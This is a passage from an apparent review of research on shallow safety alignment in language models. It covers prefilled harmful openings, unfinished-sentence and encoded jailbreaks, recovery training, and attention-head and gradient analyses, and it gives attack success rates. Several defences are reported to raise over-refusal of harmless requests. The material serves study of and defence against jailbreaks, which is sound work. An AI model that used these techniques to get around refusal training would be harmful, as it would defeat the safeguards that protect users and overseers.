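As a simplified example, suppose a model can only refuse or continue at each token. At the first token, the pretrained model refuses with a probability of 10% and the chat model with 99%, so the divergence between them is about 2.2. Further into a harmful answer, the probabilities of refusing are 5% and 6%, and the divergence is about 0.001.

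Both models have to process the same harmful answer, because the comparison is meant to show what remains of the training once the refusal has failed. Chat models seldom write such answers, so Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer all 330 HEx-PHI requests. They fed these answers to each pair of models and recorded the token probabilities at every position. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama-3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5.

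KL divergence reflects every difference between the models, including differences of style. Bach and colleagues looked at which tokens the pretrained model favoured more than the chat model did, and most were punctuation, formatting and common words. So some of the divergence at any position may be unrelated to safety.

Two models can also behave very differently despite a low per-token divergence. If a pretrained model switches to a refusal with a probability of 0.1% at each token and a chat model with a probability of 1%, the divergence is only about 0.014. Over 200 tokens, however, the first model would switch to a refusal 18% of the time and the second 87% of the time, so the KL curves need to be supplemented with a behavioural test.

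### When the answer has already begun

For that test, Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer and let Llama-2 7B Chat continue. Without these tokens, the model almost never gave harmful answers. With five tokens supplied, it gave them 42.1% of the time, rising to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with forty. The rate barely changed between twenty and forty tokens, and more than 40% of the continuations were still not harmful, so some of the safety training may affect more than the first few tokens.

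Newer models often did worse. Using different openings, Bach and colleagues measured attack success rates of 23% on Llama-2 7B Chat, 90% on Llama-3.1 8B, 86% on Qwen-2.5 7B and 96% on Qwen3 8B. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, refused less than 25% of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens.

Tests that only send harmful requests and read the answers can miss this weakness entirely. Split a harmful answer into its first token, h₁, and the rest:

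P(answer | request) = P(h₁ | request) × P(rest | request, h₁)

Qi and colleagues give an extreme case in which training lowers the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is then 0, so the model never gives this answer when asked, but it would still complete the answer every time if h₁ appeared.

The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. Suppose one model has factors of 0.001 and 0.8, and another has factors of 0.04 and 0.02. Both give the harmful answer 0.08% of the time, so they look equally safe. But if the first token appears anyway, the first model continues 80% of the time and the second continues only 2% of the time.

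That token can appear in several ways. Some services and all open models let a user write the start of the answer. Searches for nonsense strings usually aim only to make an agreeable opening more likely, since the model then continues from it. Random sampling will sometimes pick an unlikely first word, which may be why Chouldechova and colleagues got a harmful answer from Llama 2 7B Chat on most of their requests within fifty tries. Qi and colleagues think shallowness also helps explain why models lose their safety so easily in further fine-tuning.

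### Why supervised training stops at the opening

Nobody writing answers for supervised fine-tuning would naturally start explaining how to do something harmful and then refuse halfway through, so the training data contains no examples of what to do after a harmful start.

The later words of a refusal also provide little training signal. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace this to language models' tendency to continue whatever they have begun. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the derivative of the fine-tuning loss with respect to that token's raw score is p − 1, so training pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − p. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 2%, the strength is 0.98. It falls to 0.05 for a later word if the model gives that word a probability of 95% because the refusal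 is already under way.

Lyu and colleagues checked this on pretrained Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions in both refusals and harmful answers. They prove that training hardly changes the later tokens if their probabilities are close enough to 1.

The real probabilities were closer to 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum, so the proof describes an idealised case. Much of the remaining push probably affects wording, since a model that is certain to keep refusing can still phrase the next few words in many ways.

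DPO should produce deeper alignment because its rejected examples are harmful answers. But its loss depends on the probability of the whole answer, which the model can lower by making just the first token very unlikely. The preference pairs may encourage this. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the better answer in a pair is often distinguished by its early tokens.

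*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports a version of DPO that extends the effect of training beyond the first few tokens. The method keeps the standard loss but sorts the pairs from easy to hard, trains in three stages, and updates the frozen comparison model between stages. Averaged over three model families, it also lowered the success rate of five jailbreak methods by 16.5 percentage points.

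### Why reinforcement learning does the same

During reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so training hardly ever penalizes how it would continue from one.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this into a theorem. Let H_t be the harm expected from the finished answer, given its first t tokens. The training signal at position t is the average of

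Cov( H_t , ∇ log P(y_t | y_<t) )

where the gradient shows how to change the model's weights to make token y_t more likely. The covariance is zero if every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, because the training then has no reason to prefer one token over another.

If a model's agreeable openings always lead to harmful answers and its refusals never do, the choice of opening determines whether the expected harm is 0 or 1. The first tokens therefore get a strong training signal, while later tokens get none because the outcome is already settled. Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual training objective, and that more data or longer training of the same kind wouldn't deepen it.

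That conclusion depends on the opening fully determining whether the answer is harmful. If a model sometimes starts a harmful answer and then turns back to a safe one, whether it turns back affects the expected harm, so later tokens get some training signal. Part of the analysis also treats each position as having its own parameters. A real model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first token can affect later ones.

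### Do gradients fade with position?

Bach and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the structure of the training loss is another cause, because it concentrates gradients on early tokens whatever the training method. They argue that early tokens have shorter chains of dependency and influence every later prediction, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through a longer context. On this account, safety training remains incomplete for the later parts of an answer.

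This account is less convincing than the other two. The supervised loss has a separate term for every token, so late tokens get direct supervision just as early ones do. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but their evidence is that the models' probabilities change less at late tokens, which doesn't show that weak gradients are the reason.

Qi and colleagues plotted gradient sizes by token position, but they did so while training Llama-2 7B Chat on harmful answers. The first tokens had the largest gradients and the largest losses. This fits the simpler idea that training changes a model most where its predictions are furthest from the target.

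Still, Bach and colleagues have good evidence that the token probabilities left over from pretraining matter. When they penalised tokens that the pretrained version of Llama-3.1 8B gave a higher probability than the chat version did, the success rate of attacks that supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most tests of general ability changed by only a point or two.

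### Training models to recover

If the problem is a lack of examples, one remedy is to write them. Qi and colleagues built 256 recovery examples, each consisting of a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. If lentil soup were a forbidden subject, the answer in one of these examples might read, "First, rinse the lentils. I cannot help with this request." Neither people nor the model would normally write such an answer because it is incoherent.

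The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on these examples, in which the refusal came immediately half the time and otherwise followed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve the model's other abilities, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its original answers. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful start of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
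| Harmful start of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model also diverged more from the pretrained model over the later tokens of harmful answers, as Qi and colleagues had intended. Its general helpfulness fell only slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

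These gains evidently come from training the model to refuse after harmful text has begun, rather than from extra refusal training in general. Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on the same safety data with and without the harmful starts. After a harmful start of 25 tokens, the version trained on plain refusals gave harmful answers 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the version trained to recover.

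The improvement against optimised suffixes is smaller and less certain. On HEx-PHI, the success rate only halved, which suggests that these strings do more than change the opening. When Bach and colleagues repeated the comparison on AdvBench, recovery examples cut the rate from 51% to under 2%, but the 51% figure had a standard deviation of 43 points over five runs. Results vary so much between runs that neither study settles how much recovery training helps against this attack. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that recovery examples work less well against kinds of attack that the training did not cover.

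The protection also weakens as the harmful start gets longer. Lyu and colleagues trained with starts of 50 tokens, and the attack success rate rose from 4% after 25 tokens to 21% after 100. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma-2 9B after 500 harmful tokens. The ordinary chat model refused at most 1.3% of the time on four sets of requests, while a version trained with recovery examples refused between 47% and 61%. The training therefore carries over to much longer starts than the model has seen, but only about half the time. It didn't make the model more cautious about harmless requests. The trained version's refusal rate on XSTest was 12.8%, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary version.

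Young's theory explains why recovery training can reach these later positions. Adding a penalty for failing to turn back from a harmful start creates a training signal at every position. For a given harmful start, the optimal change is to add a constant β to the log-odds of a token that begins a recovery. If the pretrained model would turn back 1% of the time, a β of 5 raises this to about 60%. Recovery examples supply the harmful starts that the model has to see for the penalty to apply to them.

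None of these tests changed the grammar of a request, so they leave open whether deeper training would help with conditionals or past-tense questions.

### Harm signals deep in the answer

*Any-Depth Alignment* presents evidence that a model can continue a harmful answer while its activations still represent the harm, rather than because they no longer do. Zhang and colleagues cut off the answers in harmful and harmless conversations at various points up to 500 tokens, then inserted the template markers that normally open the model's turn. A linear classifier reading the activations at those markers could distinguish harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. The activations at the last word of the answer were much less informative.

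This is easier than judging a request, because the harmful text has already been written. The classifier alone doesn't show that the model uses the information, but the inserted markers also changed the model's behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues let the model write up to 20 tokens after the markers, it often stopped answering and refused. This brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95%, even after a harmful start of 500 tokens.

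The number of tokens is therefore only part of the explanation. The model can still refuse deep in an answer if it reaches something that looks like the start of a reply. This agrees with the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that the last template marker holds a signal about whether the model is about to refuse. Refusal training seems to teach models to refuse harmful requests at that point in the template, and they rarely do so elsewhere.

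In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) looked more closely at the first words after a harmful opening, mainly in models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, an agreeable opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harm signal at the end of the request stayed strong, but Kwon points out that this was inevitable because later tokens can't affect earlier activations.

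In a more informative test with a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the other 29. The strength of the harm signal partly predicted which requests it refused. The signal was stronger for a refused request than for an answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. The harm signal still made refusal more likely, but a strong opening usually outweighed it.

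Kwon then strengthened the harm signal at different places in the answer. Strengthening it over the first half brought refusals back to 42%, as much as strengthening it throughout. Strengthening it at the first position alone gave 9%, and over the second half only 6%, even at double strength. The answers were short, so the "first half" ended about seven tokens after the supplied opening. This result is close to what Qi and colleagues described, since the outcome depended on several early tokens rather than just one.

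A harmful opening might work by switching off a safety mechanism, or because models continue the text they are given. To separate these explanations, Kwon tested a pretrained model, which has no refusal training to switch off. Blocking attention from the early part of the answer to the opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt left it at 64%. Another pretrained model, with 7 billion parameters, gave similar results. Most of the opening's effect therefore comes from ordinary text prediction, as Lyu and colleagues also assume in their account of training.

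### Moving the decision

If training changes a model most at the point in its output where it decides whether to help, then moving that decision should move the change too. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *SHALLOWDEFEND* as a defence for long conversations, but it also tests this prediction. Their models first write an assessment of what the user wants, then state whether they will comply or refuse, and then reply. Reinforcement learning rewards them for handling the last turn correctly.

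KL measurements published in October 2026 covered models with and without this training. Both models used the same format, which matters because the format itself changes what a model writes from the first token on. The divergence spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision rather than at the start, and faded during the reply.

Young's theorem predicts this pattern. One of the two rewards that Ma and colleagues used checks only that the stated decision is correct and that some reply follows, so the reply's wording can't change the score and should get almost no training signal. The first tokens of an ordinary answer matter so much because a chat model usually makes its decision there.

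Training that involves reasoning can spread the change even further. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and reports high divergence throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety data, but little on general data. Shallowness therefore results from particular training methods, and models that reason before answering may not have it in the same form. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that the evidence fits shallow alignment in selected models, but not that safety as a whole is just a filter added on top.

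An explicit decision did make Ma and colleagues' models safer. Across five sets of harmful conversations, Llama-3.1 8B gave safe replies an average of 60% of the time originally, 66% with the new format alone, and 90% after training with the simpler reward. Removing the decision step but keeping the assessment reduced safety more than any other change they tried. But refusals of harmless XSTest requests also rose, from 10% to 20%.

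## Why models guard questions better than their own answers

Refusal training can also make a model's refusals depend on where harmful text appears. The model may refuse when the text is in the user's question but continue when the same text is in its own answer.

### The same text in the question and in the answer

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Making Them Ask and Answer*, trace this bias to training data in which harmful text is common in the user's messages but rare in the answers that the model learns from. DPO uses harmful answers as rejected examples, but it never shows the model a refusal that follows a harmful answer.

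The model therefore sees many refusals after harmful questions and hardly any after harmful text in an answer. It could still generalise from one place to the other, but the chat template marks the boundary so clearly that the model can easily learn to treat them differently. Liu and colleagues express the result as two inequalities about the same harmful text:

P(refuse | text in question) > P(refuse | text in answer)

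P(comply | text in question) < P(comply | text in answer)

They tested these on Llama-2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023, by moving harmful instructions from just before the marker that ends the user's turn to just after it. They then measured the log-perplexity of two fixed continuations, a stock refusal and the opening of a compliant answer. For a continuation y of n tokens in context x, log-perplexity is −(1/n) log P(y | x), so a higher value means a less likely continuation.

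Moving the instruction into the answer made refusal less likely in every case, but it made compliance more likely in only half of them. Both effects occurred together more often when an agreeable phrase came before the instruction. Some of the drop in refusal may have nothing to do with safety, because an answer that restates a request and then refuses it is odd writing, and any language model would give it a low probability.

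Most of the instructions were also less likely to appear in the answer than in the question. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training rarely puts harmful text in answers. Harmless instructions would probably show the same pattern, since answers seldom contain instructions of any kind, but the study did not compare the two.

The instruction received 3–5% of the model's attention when it appeared in the question and 11–15% when it appeared in the answer, whether the continuation refused or complied. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but this result is evidence against the idea that the model overlooks harmful text in its own answer.

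The last test covered five open models from 2023. Each prompt was a jailbreak that disguised a harmful request. Liu and colleagues added the opening words of a harmful answer to either the end of the question or the start of the model's answer. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Nothing added | Added to the question | Added to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B Chat | 69.2 | 9.2 | 75.8 |
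| Mistral 7B | 94.1 | 56.7 | 97.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 90.8 | 64.1 | 93.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | 95.8 | 71.6 | 99.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 100 | 90.8 | 100 |

Most of the difference comes from the question, where plainly harmful words exposed the disguised request and made the models refuse more often. In the answer, the same words raised the jailbreak's success rate only slightly, probably because the jailbreak was already getting the models to write similar words.

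Llama-2 Chat and Vicuna started from the same pretrained model, but Llama-2 Chat's gap is 67 points and Vicuna's is 9. Llama-2 Chat had more safety training and gave no harmful answers to the undisguised requests, whereas Vicuna gave them to 16%. This suggests that the gap comes from refusal training, since a model that seldom refuses questions has little protection to lose when the text moves from the question to the answer. The test doesn't completely isolate the effect of location, though. The added text included an agreement to help, so putting it in the answer also committed the model to helping.

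### Refusals that come only at the start

In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) studied the position of the refusal, rather than that of the harmful text as Liu and colleagues did. In ordinary safety data, words such as "sorry" nearly always come at the start of the answer. Yuan and colleagues call this refusal position bias and argue that models trained on such data don't learn to stop midway through an answer.

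Of 800 answers that Llama-3 8B Instruct (2024) gave to six kinds of jailbreak, 478 contained refusal words within the first five tokens. Refusal words appeared later in only two of the other 322, although some of the remaining 320 answers may have been harmless. The 70B version had 441 early refusals and also two late ones.

A model that refuses only at the start of its answer also decides when it has the least information. Some requests look harmless until the model begins to answer, such as a programming task in which the harmful part appears only as the model fills in the code. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1 8B. Right after the request, the activations at the template markers they inserted barely differed between harmful and harmless conversations, but they became easier to tell apart as the answer grew longer.

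Yuan and colleagues' training method asks for a refusal at every point in a harmful answer. For a request q, a refusal r and a harmful answer h, the loss is

−log P(r | q, h_<k) − Σ_t log P("sorry" | q, h_<t)

where h_<k is the start of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point, and the sum runs over every position t in that answer. The first term works like the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues used, with one switch from harmful text to refusal per example. The second term trains the model to write "sorry" next at every position, so a harmful answer of 200 tokens supplies 200 switches. Neither term rewards the model for writing the harmful text itself.

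The researchers applied this to pretrained models, using 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary examples. They graded the answers by hand. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3 70B as percentages. In the text-completion test, they removed the template so the model would continue the text.

| Safety training | Code completion | Text completion | Average of six jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
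| Ordinary refusals | 86.0 | 95.0 | 70.6 |
| One switch per example | 88.0 | 25.0 | 47.3 |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28.0 | 5.0 | 14.6 |
| Both | 21.5 | 4.0 | 8.8 |

Training with one switch from harmful answer to refusal per example helped a great deal against text completion attacks but did nothing against code completion attacks. DPO with the same harmful answers didn't help against code completion either, so the model needs practice at refusing at every point in a harmful answer, not just harmful answers in its training data.

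A refusal halfway through a response could come too late to prevent harm. When Yuan and colleagues recounted, treating any harmful step before the refusal as a failure, the average attack success rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%. Over-refusal was a larger problem, rising from 18.8% to 64.0% on XSTest. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data brought it back to 18.0% but raised the attack success rate to 13.2%. They measured the 18.0% on the remaining XSTest examples, so over-refusal may fall less on other harmless requests.

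How well recovery training works also depends partly on where the harmful text appears in the training examples. Lyu and colleagues inserted 25 tokens of harmful text partway through a refusal and let Llama-2 7B Chat continue. After further training on plain refusals, the model returned to the harmful subject 77% of the time. Training it to recover from harmful text at the start of an answer reduced this to 18%, compared with 4% when the harmful text in the test also came at the start. When the training examples had harmful text at varied points in the refusal, the rates were 3% for harmful text in the middle and 7% for harmful text at the start.

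### Unfinished sentences

A user can also lead a model into harmful text by leaving a sentence for it to finish. A harmless example is a message that ends, "To thicken the soup, a cook can add some". In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) compared 210 complete harmful questions with the same questions followed by an unfinished clause. They used nine kinds of clause and tested chat models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

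Every chat model gave harmful answers more often to unfinished sentences than to complete questions. Overall, the rate rose from 26% to 38%. These figures count any harmfulness score above 0, although the judge's instructions describe scores up to 0.2 as not harmful. With a stricter cutoff of 0.5, the rates were 14% and 25%, so the gap doesn't depend on the low cutoff. For Llama-3.1 8B and one kind of clause, human graders found harmful answers to 25% of the complete questions and 47% of the unfinished sentences.

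The kind of clause made a large difference. Models were most likely to give harmful answers when the clause led towards a method or a list of steps. They were safer with clauses that turned hypothetical or began a correction than with complete questions. In *Mood Matters*, however, models were least safe with conditionals, so it would be a mistake to treat everything hypothetical as one category. Here the hypothetical part was a short addition to a direct question, whereas a conditional changes the grammar of the whole request.

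When models did refuse an unfinished request, they tended to finish the sentence first, and by then they had usually produced the harmful material. Telling the model to keep the sentence going delayed the refusal further. Models thus seem less able to refuse in the middle of a sentence than just after finishing one.

The chat template complicates this result. Kim and colleagues ran two models with and without it, and their main results appear to come from runs without it. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

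| Model | Template | Complete question | Unfinished sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | No | 32.9 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Yes | 16.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 24.3 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 42.4 | 65.5 |

Without the template, nothing marks the end of the user's message, so the model is in effect continuing its own text. Adding the template nearly removed the gap for Llama, which suggests that much of its weakness came from the same question-versus-answer bias. For Qwen3-4B, the template raised both rates and widened the gap from 8 to 23 points, which missing boundaries can't explain.

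Kim and colleagues then tried to fix this weakness by fine-tuning Llama-3.1 8B on 1,000 unfinished harmful requests of three kinds, each paired with an immediate refusal. The model clearly improved on only one kind of clause. Among the kinds left out of training, it improved on one and changed little or got worse on the rest. Oddly, it improved more on complete questions, which were not in the training set.

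This test is close to one that Klerings and colleagues did not run, in which a model is trained on some grammatical forms and tested on others. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcut learning. They suggest that a distinctive phrase is easy to associate with refusal, while a common one looks too much like everyday writing to serve as a warning.

The same training made Qwen3-4B refuse sooner, but harmful answers became more frequent and the quality of the text fell. Kim and colleagues think this happened because Qwen usually responds to a harmful request by reinterpreting it as a safe one, so training it to break off with a stock refusal conflicted with how it already responded. They did not test this by training Qwen on safe reinterpretations instead. The training set also seems to have contained no ordinary conversations, and training on a thousand abrupt refusals could damage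 a small model however it usually responds.

Yuan and colleagues had much better results with a larger and more varied training set, and their method worked on several jailbreaks not seen in training. The failure on unfinished sentences is therefore evidence against patching one kind of sentence at a time, but it doesn't rule out using fine-tuning to teach a model to stop midway through an answer.

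### The pull to continue

Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with language models' tendency to continue text they have begun. This tendency conflicts with refusal training once a model has started writing harmful text.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this conflict in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. A jailbreak got the model to start a dangerous answer. Internal features that promote grammar and consistency then led it to finish the sentence, even though other features already indicated that it should refuse. It refused at the start of the next sentence. This is a single example, and Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

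The same tendency can keep a refusal going. In a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) describe a harmless question about how to detect a bomb, with "bomb" spelled out letter by letter. Claude 3.5 Haiku began to refuse, then ended the sentence by declining to help create explosives, which nobody had asked for. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, the sentence ended with an accurate description of the question instead. The model had apparently started a refusal and then filled in a request that fit it.

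Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the conflict in individual attention heads. They tested Llama-2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B on two prompts that differed only in whether an agreeable opening was inside the user's turn or after it. Both models complied far more often when it came after.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers copied the activation of one head at a time from one run to the other and measured how the next-token probabilities changed. They then switched off the most influential heads. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made harmful answers more common, and a continuation head if it made them less common. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for Llama-2 on three sets of requests, with three heads changed at once.

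| Change | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 26 | 58 |
| Safety heads off | 34 | 38 | 75 |
| Continuation heads off | 11 | 20 | 44 |
| Random heads off | 16 | 25 | 58 |
| Safety heads five times stronger | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Continuation heads five times stronger | 64 | 63 | 92 |

The three continuation heads clearly affect whether the model complies, since switching off random heads changed almost nothing. But switching off the continuation heads left most of the harmful answers in place, so they account for only a small part of the problem. The experiment also doesn't fully support their name, because Deng and colleagues sorted the heads by their effect on harmful answers and did not test whether they help the model continue ordinary text.

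The safety heads seem to do different jobs in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked the models whether requests were harmful, using a test based on Zhao and colleagues'. Switching off the safety heads in Llama-2 cut the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89% to 52%. In Qwen, switching them off changed nothing, but making them five times stronger cut recognition from 97% to 45%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the heads help Llama-2 recognise harm and help Qwen refuse. As in the earlier test, "No" can sound like a refusal, so Qwen's lower score doesn't necessarily mean it judged the requests harmless.

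The researchers also used the heads as a defence. They amplified the safety heads in one run and the continuation heads in another, then shifted the output towards the first run and away from the second. This lowered the success rate of JailbreakBench attacks on Qwen from 36% to 9%, while using random heads lowered it to 30%. Qwen's score for following instructions also fell, from 73% to 62%. All answers stopped after 32 tokens, so the study would have missed many of the refusals that Kim and colleagues saw after the end of a sentence.

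### One bias or several?

Question-versus-answer bias and refusal position bias both arise because the training data lacks refusals that come after harmful text in an answer. The token-by-token measurements of shallow alignment probably reflect this gap too.

The pull to continue comes from pretraining, before any refusal training begins. It makes the gap in the data more dangerous, since a model that hasn't been trained to stop partway through an answer will tend to carry on. But it can't be the only reason refusals cluster at the start. Diffusion language models fill in an answer over many steps and need not write from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports that their refusal words still appear mostly in the first 2% to 8% of positions. Models that imitate their training examples would show this pattern even without a pull to continue.

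Both causes probably contribute to the effect of unfinished sentences. The template has opposite effects on Llama and Qwen, which suggests that the contribution of each cause varies by model. The bias towards commands seems to have a different cause. When a command is rephrased as a question, the harmful text stays in the user's turn and the answer has not begun, so neither the text's location nor the pull to continue an answer can explain the change in refusals.

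Most of this evidence comes from open models. The tests with harmful text in different places used models from 2023 with 7 to 47 billion parameters, and the attention-head study used two 7B models. Yuan and colleagues showed that their training works at 70 billion parameters, but only on models from 2023 and 2024. Unfinished sentences had little effect on the two commercial models that Kim and colleagues tested. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness stayed below 0.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 0.05 for GPT-4o with every kind of clause. Kim and colleagues report no scores for complete questions for comparison.

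Large, recent models can also have weak protection inside the answer. Zhang and colleagues found this in both Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model from 2025. The refusal rate of gpt-oss fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

Some newer training methods judge the answer instead of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the approach OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which reinforcement learning penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards helpful ones. GPT-5 was safer than the earlier model o3 on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and its remaining failures were less severe. This approach does not assume that safety depends on refusing the question. Whether it also teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer depends on how often the model starts one during training.

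## Which explanation fits which failure

Bias towards commands, shallow alignment and refusals that come only at the start of an answer each explain particular failures. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) had earlier proposed the more general theory that safety training fails because it conflicts with a model's other goals or because it doesn't cover everything the model can do.

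### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Chat models learn from several objectives. Pretraining rewards likely text, instruction training rewards doing what the user asks, and refusal training rewards declining some requests. Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for failures in which a prompt forces the model to choose between them. For example, a prompt may contain a harmless-looking instruction about wording that the model can't follow if it refuses.

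They tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. The model answered one request when asked directly. It answered seven when told to begin with an agreeable phrase, but only two when told to begin with "Hello!" It answered eight when given rules against the usual wording of refusals, and none when given the opposite rules. So an extra instruction has little effect unless it makes refusing harder. The numbers are small, and the effect varies by model. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none of the requests when told to begin with the agreeable phrase.

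"Mismatched generalisation" means that a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training doesn't reach. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. The main example in *Jailbroken* is an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 requests written in this encoding. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one, and 29 of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't decode the requests.

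The most successful prompts got GPT-4 to answer 30 of the 32 requests, but they combined several techniques and involved both kinds of failure. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats the success of such combinations as support for mismatched generalisation. Another possible explanation is that combining techniques can also put more pressure on the model to comply.

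Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve either problem. In their view, the conflict between objectives is built into training. RLHF, as OpenAI used it, maximises roughly

reward − β · (distance from the earlier model) + γ · (fit to pretraining text)

so it trades safety against the other terms at any model size. The argument is weaker if the earlier model has already learned to refuse, because the distance penalty then protects its refusals too.

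If mismatched generalisation is the explanation, safety training has to cover every kind of input a model understands, and more capable models understand more kinds. *JailMeter* (2026), which tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, partly supports this. Newer models were generally safer, but larger ones could be more vulnerable to complex prompts because they were better at following them.

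Some apparent cases of mismatched generalisation may be scoring errors. Requests in languages with little training data are a standard example. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that such requests succeeded 96.0% of the time on three open models when the judge only matched keywords, but 2.7% of the time with a stricter judge. Most of the responses that only the keyword judge counted as successes were presumably useless answers or refusals that didn't use the keywords.

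### Refusal bias as a case of mismatched generalisation

Refusal bias fits the second part of this theory because models learn many ways of phrasing a request in pretraining, but their safety data contains far fewer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion similarly attribute their past-tense results to a failure of refusal training to generalise.

Wei and colleagues suggest that encoded requests succeed because they are so unlike anything in the safety data. The work on grammar shows that a mismatch can also occur with ordinary English, such as a conditional. The amount of rewording is a poor guide to which requests will get past refusal training, since refusals carry over to other languages better than to another tense. Unless researchers can say in advance which inputs are too far from the training data, they can call any failure a mismatch afterwards.

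Grammatical forms make the theory easier to test, because researchers can count them in the training data and change their proportions. Klerings and colleagues did both. *Jailbroken* could do neither, because the training data for GPT-4 and Claude are secret. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also tries to make the theory more precise by relating failures to the kinds of language that training covers.

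Models can also understand a request about as well after its grammar is changed. Any chat model can read a question, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo looked safe against encoded requests only because it couldn't read them.

Refusal bias also explains some over-refusal. Mismatched generalisation predicts too few refusals of harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, but not extra refusals of harmless requests in familiar ones. A model that treats commands as a sign of danger should make both errors, as Gemma-2 2B did.

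One result fits competing objectives better. Harmful commands succeeded more often after Klerings and colleagues mixed the phrasing of their safety examples, probably in part because the rest of the data taught the model to obey commands. Both problems can therefore affect the same request.

### Refusal-escape directions

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) analyze mathematically whether a model's refusals could depend only on harm. They represent a request as an array of numbers and a jailbreak as a continuous path from the original request to the altered one. Real prompts change in whole tokens, so most points on the path don't correspond to any text.

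Their main assumption is that, near a harmful request, only some directions of change affect how harmful the model takes the request to be. Call this set of directions U. A small step at right angles to U leaves the perceived harm unchanged. Now let g be the gradient, with respect to X, of the model's tendency to answer rather than refuse. The refusal-escape direction is what remains of g after removing the part that lies in U:

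R = g − (part of g in U)

If R is zero, no small change can affect refusal without also affecting perceived harm. Otherwise, a step along R makes the model more likely to answer while the perceived harm stays the same.

For example, the earlier toy model adds four points to a request's harm score if the request is a command. If h is harm and f is how much the request resembles a command, the tendency to answer is −(h + 4f), with gradient (−1, −4). Removing the harm part leaves R = (0, −4), so making the request less like a command moves the model towards answering. Without the four extra points for commands, R would be zero.

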